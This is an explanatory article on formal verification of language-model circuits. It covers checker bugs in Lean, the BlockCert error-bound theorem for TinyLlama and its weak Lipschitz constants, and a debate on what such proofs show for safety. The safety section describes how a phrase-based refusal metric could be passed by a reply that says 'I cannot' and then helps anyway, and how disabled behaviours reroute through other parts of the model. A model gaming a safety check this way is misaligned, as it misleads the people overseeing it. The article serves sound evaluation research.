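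More fixes followed in August. One bug let through a false proof that nanoda also accepted. Lean's developers believe that Carneiro's checker, Lean4Lean, was unaffected. An OpenAI researcher used the company's internal models to find another bug.

These exploits required carefully crafted input, which an honest exporter is very unlikely to produce by accident. Errors in large-integer arithmetic are a more plausible risk for an honest circuit proof. Exact weights can produce integers with over a hundred digits, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) warns that older versions of GMP, the library Lean uses for large integers, can give wrong results in rare cases. Using a current version of Lean and running a second checker that doesn't share its code addresses both problems.

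### BlockCert: a Lean theorem with measured inputs

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) combines a theorem proved in Lean 4 with measurements on real language models. Its main example is TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, which has 22 blocks. For each block B, Andric builds a surrogate B̂, a second version of the block that runs in a simple Python interpreter. A certificate records how closely the two match on a set of prompts.

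The theorem is about what happens when surrogates replace all the blocks. A function is L-Lipschitz if its outputs are never more than L times as far apart as its inputs. Number the blocks from 0 to 21, and suppose that for each block i:

- ‖B̂ᵢ(x) − Bᵢ(x)‖ ≤ εᵢ for every x
- both Bᵢ and B̂ᵢ are Lᵢ-Lipschitz

Then the original model F and the surrogate model F̂ satisfy, for every x,

‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖ ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · L₂₁

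The proof bounds the gap between the two models block by block. If the gap before block i is d, the block can turn it into a gap of at most Lᵢ · d, and replacing the block with its surrogate adds at most εᵢ. The bound therefore multiplies each block's error by the constants of all later blocks. An error in the first block passes through 21 more blocks, so if every constant is 2, the bound multiplies that error by 2²¹, about 2.1 million.

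| Lipschitz constant of every block | Multiplier for an error in the first block | Bound if every block's error is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 1.1 | 7.4 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | about 5,000 | about 150 |
| 2 | about 2.1 million | about 42,000 |

The next thing to ask is where the errors and constants came from.

| Ingredient | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The composition theorem | Lean proof |
| The errors εᵢ | Measurements on ten prompts, 251 tokens in all |
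| Attention's part of the constants | A calculation from the weights, outside Lean |
| The MLPs' part of the constants | Bounds from the verifier auto-LiRPA for five blocks, within a ball of radius 1 |

The theorem requires error bounds and constants that hold for every x, and the measured errors don't meet that condition. The MLP bounds are certified only within a small region. Andric calls the certificates empirical summaries and says the bound for the whole model is conditional.

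The constants are also far too large to be useful. For the five blocks in Andric's table, they range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If all 22 blocks had the smallest constant, the first block's error would be multiplied by about 10¹⁰⁹. The real amplification seems to be much smaller. When he deliberately weakened the MLP in block 15, the change was at most about 4.3 there and 42 at the end of the model, six blocks later, which is a factor of roughly 1.5 per block.

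The measurements cast doubt on the assumption that the constants are 1. The largest error in the table is 0.041, so with constants of 1, 22 such errors could add up to at most 0.90. With surrogates in place, however, the model's activations differed from the original's by up to 2.13. The blocks may amplify errors, or a block missing from the table may have a much larger error. The comparison could also be faulty, because the average error in the worst layer was 2.03, suspiciously close to the maximum.

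The theorem adds little for the ten prompts. Its proof uses each block's error only at the activations the original model produces, which are the ones Andric recorded, but anyone who has run those prompts can compare the final outputs directly. The measured errors give no guarantee on other prompts. The theorem would become useful if someone proved error bounds and small Lipschitz constants over a whole region of inputs.

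The certificates don't explain the blocks, because each surrogate is a copy of its block's weights. The small errors come only from numerical differences between two programs. A "certified" block can exceed the error threshold of 0.01 on up to 6 per cent of tokens. The certificates are still useful as records, because they contain hashes of the surrogate's files and a separate program recomputes every measurement. But they identify the original model only by name, so an auditor should compare the copied weights with the official checkpoint.

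### What circuit proofs are worth for safety

Critics of circuit verification argue that the properties that matter for safety are too vague to prove. "Doesn't deceive the user" is much harder to define than the correct closing quote. Any formula for it will be a substitute, and a proof guarantees only the substitute. Andric used a crude substitute in one experiment, counting a reply to a harmful request as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" and nothing from a list of harmful phrases. A reply that began with "I cannot" and then gave the help in words not on the list would have counted too, so a proof that a model meets this standard on every prompt wouldn't rule out such replies.

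They also argue that a verified circuit leaves the rest of the model free to behave differently. Somani's GPT-2-sized model still closed 98 per cent of the quotes correctly with both program heads switched off. When he replaced attention heads with programs in a model of about 8,000 parameters and retrained it, that model also did the task without needing the programs. When he trained it to depend on them, the behaviour moved to a later head. Proving that a dangerous circuit is disabled therefore wouldn't show that the behaviour is gone. That would take a proof that no other route exists, which is a claim about the whole model. An attacker can also choose inputs outside the domain of the proof.

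Defenders of circuit verification accept that they can't prove a language model safe, and compare the work to debugging ordinary software. Nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash, but a proof that one routine never writes outside its own memory rules out a class of faults. A claim about every input in a domain is similarly useful because a single counterexample refutes it and gives the engineer a specific failure to investigate. After a repair, engineers can check the claim again to see whether the fault is gone and the circuit still makes the right decisions elsewhere in the domain.

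Somani argues that even when a domain is small enough to test every input, verification provides what a list of answers can't, such as a proof of robustness to infinitely many small changes and a chain from weights to result that others can audit.

Some narrow claims cover the whole model and don't require a definition of harm. For example, Somani's constrained calibration can't have created a new route around the program heads on any input, including prompts outside his list. A weight-sparse model could support a similar claim, that one component can't affect another on any input because no chain of nonzero weights leads from the first to the second. Normalisation and the selection of the largest activations would have to count as connections, since both let one value affect many others.

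The critics' case is strongest against claims that a behaviour has been removed from a model, because such claims depend on every route by which the model could produce it. It is much weaker against a proof that finds a fault in a circuit or confirms its repair. An auditor should therefore check whether the theorem covers what the announcement claims. A theorem about the circuit is enough to support "this circuit chooses the right quote on these 1,280 prompts", but "the model can no longer do this" requires a theorem that also covers the rest of the model.
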